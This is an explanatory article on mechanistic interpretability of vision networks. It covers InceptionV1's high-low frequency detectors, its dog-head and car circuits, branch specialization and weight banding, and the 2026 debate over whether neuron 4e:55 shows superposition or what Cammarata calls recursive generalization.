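
There are too many weights to check this claim by eye. Conv2d2 has 192 neurons, and each has a 3×3 square of expanded weights to a given detector, which makes 1,728 numbers per detector. Schubert and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with products of much shorter lists. With two factors, the approximation is

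W(a→b, x, y) ≈ h(a) · H_b(x, y) + l(a) · L_b(x, y)

Here W is the expanded weight from neuron a in conv2d2 to detector b at position (x, y). The numbers h(a) and l(a) measure how strongly neuron a belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and they are the same for all the detectors. H_b and L_b are 3×3 maps that show where each group excites or inhibits detector b, so each detector has only 18 numbers of its own. If a fine-texture neuron has h = 0.9 and l = 0, and the map H_b has 1 on the left and −1 on the right, that neuron's weights are 0.9 on the left and −0.9 on the right.

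The factorization is one-sided because the memberships cannot be negative but the maps can. The two maps are nearly exact opposites, so a method that allowed negative memberships could have merged both groups into a single factor, with fine textures counted as positive and smooth ones as negative. Keeping memberships nonnegative makes each factor a list of neurons that a person can look up.

The opposite signs also make the computation easy to follow. In a simplified detector that prefers fine texture on the left, all map values are 1 or −1. If the high-frequency group has a strength of 5 on the left and the low-frequency group has a strength of 4 on the right, the total is 9. Swapping the two sides gives −9, which ReLU turns into zero. If gravel fills the whole window, the high-frequency group has a strength of 5 on both sides, so the total is 5 − 5 = 0 and the texture alone does not excite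 the detector.

### How real are the two groups?

This method returns two factors whenever it is set to find two, even if the network doesn't have two groups of inputs, so the researchers tested each factor separately. They treated each one as a weighted combination of neurons and measured its response to artificial images filled with a single frequency at different rotations. The high-frequency combination responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency one to coarse patterns. Rotation had little effect on either, as one would expect if a detector's direction comes from the arrangement of the weights.

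The architecture might still explain why the split looks so clean. InceptionV1 passes the output of conv2d2 through a bottleneck of a few channels before the 3×3 convolution, which forces the weights into a form much like the factorized one. Schubert and colleagues raised this possibility and found similar factors in other networks that lack the bottleneck. They don't report how much of the original weights the two factors reproduce.

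The neuron conv2d2:181 looked like an exception among the inputs to 3a:70 because it already responds to a contrast between textures, but its weights follow the pattern of the high-frequency group, perhaps with a slight positive bias. If it had passed on information about the direction of that contrast, the weights should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle. The neuron may just respond more strongly to fine textures than to coarse ones. The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which might explain why the fine side of the feature visualizations contains only those colours.

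### From texture to object boundaries

In mixed3b, this information feeds mainly into boundary detectors, neurons that respond where one object ends and another begins. They combine several kinds of evidence, including edges and changes in colour and frequency. Either side of a boundary can be in focus, and these neurons respond largely regardless of which side has the fine texture. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345, for example, has strong positive weights from neurons that respond to fine texture on the left and from neurons that respond to it on the right.

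A change in frequency can also inhibit neurons through negative weights. This happens in some neurons at places where an object should be continuous, because a boundary there would be evidence against the shape they detect. A change in frequency excites the double boundary detector 3b:314 where there should be a boundary and inhibits it where there should be none.

To see where the detectors have most influence, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the whole family. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. This is the detectors' largest use, but they also contribute to neurons for bumps, curve-like shapes and textures. These findings come from reading weights, and the researchers did not report removing the detectors and measuring the effect, so it is unclear how much worse 3b:345 would perform using only edges and colour.

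### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet. Each match was a single neuron, not a combination of several, and appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers also factorized the weights into these detectors in AlexNet, ResNet and InceptionV3, and each time found one high-frequency and one low-frequency group. This is stronger evidence for universality than similar feature visualizations, because both the feature and the way it is built recur across networks.

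Two neuroscientists had already come across such neurons in AlexNet. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) wanted to understand neurons in the macaque brain that prefer blurred shapes to sharp ones. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited or suppressed each unit in its second convolutional layer. Some units responded best to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. They inspected all 256 units by eye and judged that 36 were mainly of this kind and another 16 were partly so.

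The shape test had missed many of these units. Blurring a whole shape raises the response on the side that prefers blur and lowers it on the side that prefers detail, so the two effects can cancel. Revealing the preference required natural photographs, and the count still depended on viewers' judgement.

The idea behind the circuit is older still. Malik and Perona (1990) proposed a model of human vision that finds texture boundaries with wide "odd-symmetric" mechanisms, in which one half of the filter is the negative mirror image of the other. The maps in InceptionV1 have roughly this form. Neuroscientists had also found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to boundaries between textures. Vision scientists had therefore proposed something close to this feature decades before the OpenAI researchers were surprised to find it in InceptionV1, which developed it while learning to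 classify photographs.

The networks have a lot in common, which limits what we can conclude from their agreement. All are convolutional, and most were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs often show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places had matches for three directions, and these were only approximate. Similar training pictures may explain much of the resemblance.

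### Comparable cells in the mouse

A brain is a better test because it did not learn from ImageNet. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied the first area of the mouse's cortex to process signals from the eyes. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used these networks to make 20 images for each neuron that differed as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of the model neuron's maximum response. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice.

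This resembles feature visualization with a diversity reward, except that the researchers could check the results in living brains. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image, not far below the predicted 85%.

Many neurons had a window in two parts. One part responded to a particular texture wherever it was cropped, while the other needed a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. Images that combined a fixed pattern with a shifting texture produced 86% of the response to the original diverse images, while images that filled the entire window with shifting texture produced only 31%.

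In 76.5% of the neurons, the shifting part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. The researchers then made test images from the outlines of birds in photographs, filling the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and angles. The model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary. For 39.2%, only the frequency changed across the best boundary, and for another 38.3%, both frequency and angle changed.

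Ding and colleagues note that these cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. The similarity is real, but the evidence for it is uneven. They confirmed the two-part structure in live mice, but the evidence that the cells prefer boundaries between frequencies comes from the model, which is itself a convolutional network fitted to responses to ImageNet photographs. In a release from the University of Göttingen, co-author Andreas Tolias called the cells' responses "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". Other experiments show that mice can use texture to tell objects apart, but none of this establishes that mice rely on these cells to do so.

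The cells also differ from the neurons in InceptionV1. Their fine-texture side tolerates shifts and their smooth side does not, a difference that the InceptionV1 study did not test for. They are also much more common. Most of the sampled mouse neurons prefer different frequencies in the two parts of their window, compared with 6% of neurons in mixed3a. Mice may be a poor guide to other animals, since work discussed in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) suggests that complex features appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. Ding and colleagues want the comparison made in monkeys.

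The mouse study supports the universality claim that similar features recur, and makes it less likely that these detectors are a by-product of training on photographs. It provides much less evidence about circuits. Ding and colleagues examined the wiring of 706 connected pairs of neurons from a separate map of mouse cortex, and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that feed them. But they did not trace the inputs to a two-part cell to see whether those inputs divide into fine-texture and smooth-texture groups, as the inputs to 3a:110 do.

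## Dog heads and cars: how object detectors are assembled from parts

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors respond to simple properties of small patches. InceptionV1 has to combine such properties to recognize whole objects in a photograph. *Zoom In* described two circuits in the network's middle layers that help do this, one that detects dog heads and one that detects cars.

### Two pathways for one head

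ImageNet's categories include about a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues picked out a group that spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Over three of these layers, the neurons form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. Both then excite another set of neurons, which respond to dog heads facing either way.

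Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evidence for a left-facing head at one position in a photograph is 6. The evidence for a right-facing head is 2 rather than 0, because fur and eyes count a little towards both. If each pathway inhibits the other with a weight of −1, the left total is 6 − 2 = 4 and the right total is 2 − 6 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero. A later neuron adds the two outputs, so its activation is 4. Mirroring the photograph swaps the outputs to 0 and 4, and the later neuron's activation is still 4. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and then responds to either one.

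The inhibition matters most for images that fit neither case well. If a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts gives evidence of 4 for each direction, the two pathways cancel and the later neuron stays at zero. Olah and colleagues compare this to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A cruder detector that just added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared would respond to the jumble as strongly as to a real head. The researchers thought the network could easily have learned this cruder version, and were somewhat surprised that training produced separate pathways.

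The real circuit is less tidy than the example because some parts of heads also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing the left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues don't say how strong these connections are, so a jumbled head might still excite the later neurons to some extent. The direct connections may also help detect a dog looking straight at the camera, which faces neither left nor right. Joining the left and right cases explains why the detector responds to heads facing either way, but not every kind of indifference to pose.

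Mirrored pairs of neurons are common in the middle layers, where rotated families like the curve detectors become rarer. This is probably because a mirrored photograph of a dog looks natural and an upside-down one does not. Olah and colleagues describe a pair of neurons that respond to a person beside an animal, one for each arrangement. Human detectors excite each neuron on the person's side and inhibit it on the animal's side, while dog detectors do the reverse.

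Other research provides some evidence that networks join left and right views. According to *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, neurons in one face area of the macaque brain respond similarly to left and right profiles, and the same tuning emerges in the fully connected layers of networks trained to recognise objects. These layers come near the end of a network, so the dog-head circuit joins its views earlier. Similar responses also needn't come from similar wiring.

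A closer parallel comes from InceptionV1 itself. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found features in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right that both lead to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c. To find the links, Bozoukov removed the activations most closely related to a feature, found which activations changed most in the next layer, and matched those activations to the most similar feature in that layer. This adds an intervention that *Zoom In* lacked, though the labels are imprecise. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the picture in another.

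### Where the head has to be

The weights between these neurons also specify where a part should be. Neurons 4b:443 and 4b:429 respond to a dog's head together with its neck, one for dogs facing left and the other for dogs facing right. When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck. For the head detectors that Olah and colleagues show, the weights are positive only on the matching side, so a head on the wrong side of the neck does not add to the neuron's total input.

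The neurons that combine left-facing and right-facing heads also have to account for position, because the snout is on the left of the head in one case and on the right in the other. Their positive weights extend from the centre of the window in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing heads, so the snout ends up in about the same place either way. If the weights for both covered the same area, the neurons would respond to heads with snouts scattered across the window.

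### Windows above wheels

The car neuron, 4c:447, is a simpler example because it is assembled in one step. Olah and colleagues trace it to three neurons in mixed4b, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The window detector excites the car neuron at the top of its receptive field and inhibits it at the bottom, and the wheel detector does the opposite. The body detector excites the car neuron, especially in the lower part of the field.

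The following weights are invented and more regular than the real ones, but they show how the arrangement works. Each cell gives the weights for the left, centre and right positions in that row.

| Row | Window detector | Body detector | Wheel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

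Suppose a photograph of a car activates the window detector by 3 at the top centre, the body detector by 2 in the middle, and the wheel detector by 2 in each bottom corner. All other activations are zero, and the car neuron has a bias of −4. The total is

3 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 5

so the activation is 5. Now turn the car upside down, and assume that the part detectors still recognise their parts. The window is at the bottom centre and the wheels are in the top corners, so the total is

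−3 + 2 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −9

and ReLU turns it into zero. If every weight were 1, both arrangements would give a total of 5, and the neuron could not tell them apart.

A weighted sum favours the right arrangement but doesn't require it. With the same invented weights, a very strong response from the window detector at the top could excite the car neuron even if the photograph contained no wheels. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test the neuron on photographs of windows without cars.

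*Visualizing Weights* offers a partial check on the choice of three inputs. At each position in the car neuron's window, Voss and colleagues combined the weights from all the earlier neurons into one direction and made a feature visualization of it. The grid of images shows windows above wheels, so the pattern holds when all the inputs are included. The method works poorly where one position responds to several very different things, because a single image can't show them all.

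### How much of the detector the diagram explains

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies choosing these three connections to the car neuron and how much of its response they preserve. They also pointed out that the diagram moves the problem back one layer, to explaining how the network detects a wheel.

Their method removes connections and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. They score each grid of weights by multiplying its contribution by how much a small change in that contribution would alter the chosen neuron, and they keep the grids with the highest scores. They then show the full and reduced networks 2,000 photographs and measure how closely the neuron's responses agree. In one case, they cut the 12,864 grids leading to a neuron in AlexNet to 13, and its responses still correlated strongly with the originals.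 Other neurons lost much of their original behaviour as they removed more connections, so a short diagram may be nearly complete for some neurons but badly incomplete for others. Choosing connections by the size of their weights, the usual way of drawing a diagram by hand, preserved responses less well than their method.

There is less evidence for the dog-head and car circuits than for the curve detectors. For the pose-independent dog detector, Olah and colleagues relied mainly on feature visualization, dataset examples and the weights. They published no blind labelling or response measurements like those for curves. They suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but acknowledged that such methods take a lot of effort for complex features. A dog's head also varies in breed, lighting, expression and much else.

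No one in the project has replaced these circuits with hand-written ones either, as Olah and Cammarata did for curves. That would be much harder, because no simple geometric rule describes fur or a snout. Olah and colleagues also picked the dog-head circuit because it struck them as particularly interesting, so we can't tell from it how many circuits in the middle layers are equally clear. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

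They planned to return to the dog heads and test their account by editing the weights, but the nine articles that Distill lists for the series include no detailed study of dog heads. The test could be simple. If their account is right, mirroring only the head weights of 4b:443 should make the neuron prefer heads on the wrong side of the neck, and removing the inhibition between the two pathways should make the circuit respond more strongly to jumbled heads.

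### Related features in the same branch

The Distill researchers also looked for patterns larger than a single circuit. Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of four parallel branches, which process the same input separately before the network joins their outputs. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that related features often end up in the same branch. All nine detectors in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 neurons. If features fell into branches at random, the odds of all 30 landing there would be less than one in 10²⁰.

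These odds rule out chance, but they don't show that branching causes the sorting. The 5×5 branch also has larger windows than its neighbours, which might suit certain features. The researchers counter that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features, yet their 5×5 branches specialise in different things. They suspect a feedback loop in training, in which the first part of a branch learns features that help the second part, and the second part comes to rely on them.

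Their experiments began with AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned coarse colour detectors. The same division appeared when the researchers retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained such models on photographs of places.

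They then looked for the division in a network whose first two layers have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between those layers. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would sort its features by detail as well as colour. A small network with four branches did roughly that, with two mostly black-and-white branches and two colour branches that handled different levels of detail. The branches therefore seem to make an existing tendency more visible. In AlexNet's later layers, they saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

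Bozoukov extended the search to the layers that contain dog-head detectors. In most layers from mixed4b to mixed4e, the 5×5 branch tends to specialize in animals. In the earlier layers it responds to animals in particular positions or facing particular ways, and in the later ones to particular species. The specialization is partial, since the animal-face feature in mixed4c has only about 40% of its strength in the 5×5 branch.

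### Bands in the final layer

A second pattern appears in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, where pictures of nearly every neuron's weights show horizontal stripes. Schubert found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) investigates their cause. The stripes mean that the neurons respond to how high up something is relative to other things, and hardly at all to whether it is on the left or right.

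The likely reason is global average pooling, which averages each neuron's grid of activations into one number. This discards position, so the researchers suspected that the last layer encodes vertical position in its weights before pooling. AlexNet, which doesn't use global average pooling, has no bands.

They tested this on a simplified network that reliably develops bands:

- Turning every training image by 90 degrees turned the bands too, so the bands come from the photographs and not from a bug.
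- Removing the pooling step removed the bands. But the final layer then needed 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, meaning that it learned details of its training images that did not carry over to new ones.
- Averaging only along each row, which keeps vertical position, removed the bands from the last layer. To the researchers' surprise, clear bands were still visible in the layer before it.

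The researchers repeated the first two experiments on InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. The rotation result held in all three, but VGG19 kept its bands after the pooling step was removed. Pooling therefore helps cause banding in some networks, but it can't be the whole explanation.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) separately supports the idea that position can survive pooling. Islam and colleagues placed small pictures on a blank grid and trained networks to report which square each picture was in. One network gave its answer directly from the pooled numbers and was right every time. In another, they shuffled the pooled numbers before the final layer, and its accuracy on a grid of 49 squares was only 21%. The same shuffling reduced accuracy at recognising the pictures only from 82% to 70%. Information about position therefore depended mainly on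 which neuron carried which number. Because these networks were trained to report position, the experiment shows that pooled activations can carry this information, but not that InceptionV1 uses banded weights to do so.

Petrov and colleagues don't know whether banding is good for a network. It preserves useful information about position, but if that information could reach the output some other way, the last layer's neurons might be able to represent more about how features relate to one another.

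## The cat-and-car neuron: one piece of evidence read in two ways

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For six years it was the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, and such neurons persuaded much of the field to stop interpreting networks one neuron at a time. Nick Cammarata helped make the example famous as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020). In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it, along with a second example in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs.

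### The reading of 2020

Feature visualizations of neuron 4e:55 showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to each of these separately, not to "some subtle shared feature" of cat faces and car fronts.

A neuron can respond to several cases without being polysemantic. The dog-head neurons respond to heads facing left or right, but both cases are dog heads. The glossary in *Zoom In* calls any neuron with several cases "multifaceted" and reserves "polysemantic" for those whose cases are unrelated. Someone who doesn't see what a neuron's cases share will therefore mislabel it as polysemantic.

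The other example starts from 4c:447, the car neuron that responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues reported that in the next layer, the network spread its car feature over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although one might have expected another car neuron there, perhaps a better one.

This looked like stronger evidence than 4e:55. A neuron that mixes cats and cars might only mean that training failed to separate them. But here the network had already isolated cars in one neuron and then mixed them with something else, so Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They called this superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can use dog neurons to represent cars too, provided that later neurons can distinguish the two.

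An invented example shows how a later neuron could tell cars from dogs. Suppose a dog gives three dog neurons activations of 1, 3 and 1, while a car gives them 2, 0 and 2. A later neuron with weights of 1, −1 and 1 receives 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 from the car and 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 from the dog. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the later neuron responds only to the car, although none of its inputs is a car neuron. Storing a feature this way is useful only if some later neuron has weights that decode it, and *Zoom In* gives no example of one.

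### Three features in two dimensions

The general argument for superposition is mathematical. A layer with two dimensions can hold two features without any overlap, one along each axis. To fit in a third, the network can point the three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer holds the vector

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

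To read the first feature, a later neuron uses the two coordinates of d₁ as its weights and then applies ReLU. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the result is

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

The other two features work the same way. If every feature is either absent (0) or present (1), there are three interesting cases:

| Features present | Vector h | Readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
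| The first only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. Two together come through at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

How much this costs depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error is

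3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The network can instead give two features an axis each and drop the third. Its error is then 1 whenever the third feature is present, so its average error is p. For features that occur in 1% of inputs, sharing gives an average error of about 0.00015 and dropping one gives 0.01, which is 66 times as much. For features that occur in 60% of inputs, sharing gives 0.86 and dropping one gives 0.6. The two errors are equal when p is about 0.46.

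This result depends on ReLU. Without it, a feature that occurs alone would produce readings of −0.5 for the other two, for a total squared error of 0.5. The average error for rare features would then be about 1.5p, and dropping the third feature would be better.

Elhage and colleagues let small networks find such arrangements for themselves in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each network compressed a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions with a table of weights W, and then tried to recover them as

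x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of biases. The researchers controlled how often each feature occurred and how much an error on it counted. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Networks with it could, and besides the pentagon they found other regular arrangements, such as triangles. Features that tended to occur together received directions closer to perpendicular, while features that seldom met were more likely to overlap. In another experiment, networks learned to calculate the absolute values of their inputs, and single neurons began to help with several inputs at once when the inputs were rare. So superposition can affect computation as well as storage.

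These experiments showed that ordinary training can produce superposition and that it helps when features are rare. But the researchers built in the conditions that favour it. They supplied a fixed list of features, provided too few dimensions, and penalized the network for every feature it failed to recover. InceptionV1 only has to classify photographs, so it doesn't need to recover every property of its input, and it can merge two properties if telling them apart doesn't help it classify. Also, no ReLU acts on the compressed vector in the main toy model, so the vector can contain negative numbers, which makes it more like a transformer's residual stream than like InceptionV1's neurons.

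### A shared shape

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that develops and sells interpretability technology, and calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis". The essay claims that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, published the day after the essay, describes two changes of method behind this claim. The first concerns feature visualization, which searches for an image that produces the highest possible activation and can reach it through shortcuts. ImageNet contains so many animals that whiskers and fur tend to appear in the image even if the neuron detects something simpler. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the synthetic image had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs. This directly addresses the weakness Geirhos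 and colleagues had found, that visualizations and photographs take largely different paths through a network.

The team also studied what inhibits the neuron. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat excited 4e:55, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered its total. If the neuron detected cats and cars separately, there would be no particular reason for the things that inhibit it to share a shape. The inhibition is also evidence against the neuron responding to another feature cats and cars might share, a pair of round eyes or headlights. However, ReLU sets negative totals to zero before they reach later layers, so this evidence is about what the neuron's weights compute rather than what it passes on.

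The flames and the water jets are the most persuasive part, because nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars would have expected them. Still, a V might excite the neuron only a little, and fur or shiny metal might excite it more. The curve researchers settled similar questions with drawings, and the same could be done here by drawing Vs of different widths on a blank background, then adding fur, whiskers or headlights and measuring how much each contributes. Cat legs, which were part of the original description, would also need an explanation.

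### Dogs that face the camera

Leiphone reports that the team used AI agents to study the car-and-dog circuit by removing connections and tracing gradients, which measure how a small change in one neuron affects another. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so a search for the image that activates these neurons most strongly usually ended at a dog. If so, it is unsurprising that a car neuron connects to them, because many photographs show cars from the front. These neurons then pass the signal on to both car and dog categories.

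Cammarata's strongest objection to the 2020 reading is that "nothing reads that combination". With the invented numbers above, this means that no later neuron has weights of 1, −1 and 1. The network would gain nothing from a hidden code that no later neuron decoded. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

The claim that there is no decoder depends on how thoroughly people have looked for one, since a decoder could consist of several neurons with small weights or lie more than one layer further on. InceptionV1 also goes on to name different types of car, so something in the next layer must still carry the information that the object is a car. Cammarata attributes the circuit to ordinary composition, in which later neurons combine properties that each make sense alone. But a car neuron that adds up "seen head-on", "metallic"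 and "has wheels" also responds to a combination. This is composition rather than superposition if each input contributes something a person would recognise as evidence for a car.

An ablation could test this. If one of the disputed neurons detects objects that face the camera, removing it should make the network worse at recognising cars from the front but hardly affect how well it recognises them from the side. If the neuron is part of a hidden code for cars, removing it should affect recognition from both angles.

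### How a neuron acquires new meanings

Some neurons respond to things that don't share one neat property. For these, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others during training, each building on an earlier one. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between "iy" and "do it yourself" is hard to see from the finished neuron alone, but watching the neuron during training would show the two small steps between them. Cammarata and others suggested the idea in 2021, in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, before he had watched neurons change over training.

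Both theories allow a neuron to have several meanings, but they give different reasons why those meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, two features share a neuron because they don't interfere, so a researcher who knows one meaning can infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, the other meanings should be close to the first, so a researcher can use it to look for them.

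A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so it is easy to make one up afterwards. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Such a story becomes evidence only if the saved stages of training show the meanings appearing in that order. Even then, one would want to know how often people could find an equally short chain between two things chosen at random. Cammarata says the pattern holds in every case he has examined, but that relies on his judgement alone of what counts as a small step.

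Recursive generalization would also solve only part of the practical problem. If two neurons each have several meanings, the weight between them would still be ambiguous, even if those meanings share a history. Someone tracing a circuit would have to find out which meanings matter for a given input. Knowing the history would mainly help them narrow down where to look.

### Retraining InceptionV1

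The unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason to believe that networks pack concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata recalls that when the researchers first studied that layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Leiphone puts the share at an estimated 5%. Cammarata now blames an architecture whose later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

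To test this, he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the new version are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

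This is the most important result in the essay, because superposition is supposed to follow from a shortage of neurons. If a network of the same size, trained on the same photographs, has a readable last layer, the shortage can't have forced InceptionV1 to be unreadable. The old estimate came from the old tools, so part of the rise may reflect better visualizations, but not all of it, because the original architecture's deep layers are still messy when Cammarata retrains it. The figures also depend on what the judge accepts as easily interpretable, and volunteers who compared older and newer image models did not find the newer ones easier to read.

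The retrained network is also a different network, so its readable neurons don't show what the unreadable ones in the original were doing. Cammarata's evidence about those comes from following the least legible neurons he could find as he retrained the original architecture. He writes that they were "overgrowing locally" into reasonable neighbouring territory, which would make them an extreme case of recursive generalization.

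A more drastic experiment tested the shortage directly. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream to carry information around a layer, so everything the later layers received had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced the ten detectors for curves at particular angles, while two others responded to various circles.

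Someone who believes in superposition could accept this result. In the worked example, sharing helps only with features that are absent most of the time, and many features of mixed3b are common. Even 3b:379, which responds only to curves at one angle, has a positive total in 11% of cases. The toy networks also merged correlated features into one when they ran out of room, so broader neurons aren't evidence against the theory by themselves. How much accuracy the squeezed network lost also matters, because a network that no longer represents rare features doesn't have to fit them in. Squeezing a late layer, where features such as particular animal breeds and car models are rare, would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

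### Where the two accounts disagree

The two theories make different predictions about several things that researchers can measure:

| What to measure | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which things share a neuron | Things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related | Things that resemble each other or often appear in related contexts |
| What happens with fewer neurons | Each neuron takes on more unrelated things | Each neuron covers a broader but coherent category |
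| How later neurons use the layer | Some recover a hidden feature from a pattern across several neurons | Each connection makes sense alone |
| How meanings appear in training | A new meaning can be far from the old ones | A new meaning grows out of an old one |
| What drives the neuron in each case | Largely separate inputs | Inputs that overlap |

The cat-and-car neuron can't settle the question in the first row because it fits both theories. Cat faces and car fronts rarely occur together, as superposition requires, and they share a shape, as Cammarata's account requires. To test one theory against the other, researchers would need to look at many neurons and compare the pairs of things that share a neuron with pairs that occur together just as rarely but don't share one.

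The last row may be easier to test. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) developed a method that finds which part of the earlier layers is responsible for each thing a polysemantic neuron responds to. They then treat the neuron as several "virtual" neurons, each with its own circuit and a single meaning. Applied to 4e:55, the method could show whether cat faces and car fronts excite the neuron through the same detectors for slanting lines, or through separate ones, for fur and eyes in cats and metal and headlights in cars. The second result would favour the 2020 reading, even if both objects are V-shaped.

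Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports both readings. Gorton used them to find curve features at angles that no single neuron in the family covers, which suggests that combinations of neurons carry information that we would miss by reading neurons one at a time. Cammarata, by contrast, found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and Leiphone concludes that such features may be artefacts of the tool. Both results could be right, since an autoencoder's features depend on its settings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, says that Cammarata considers the importance of combinations an open question.

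Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disputes the broader conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports the objection that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. The objection is reasonable, because "clean" in the essay means only that a neuron's meanings belong together in a way a person can follow, not that each neuron has one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". According to the summary of the MIT Technology Review interview, Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of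 the best models.

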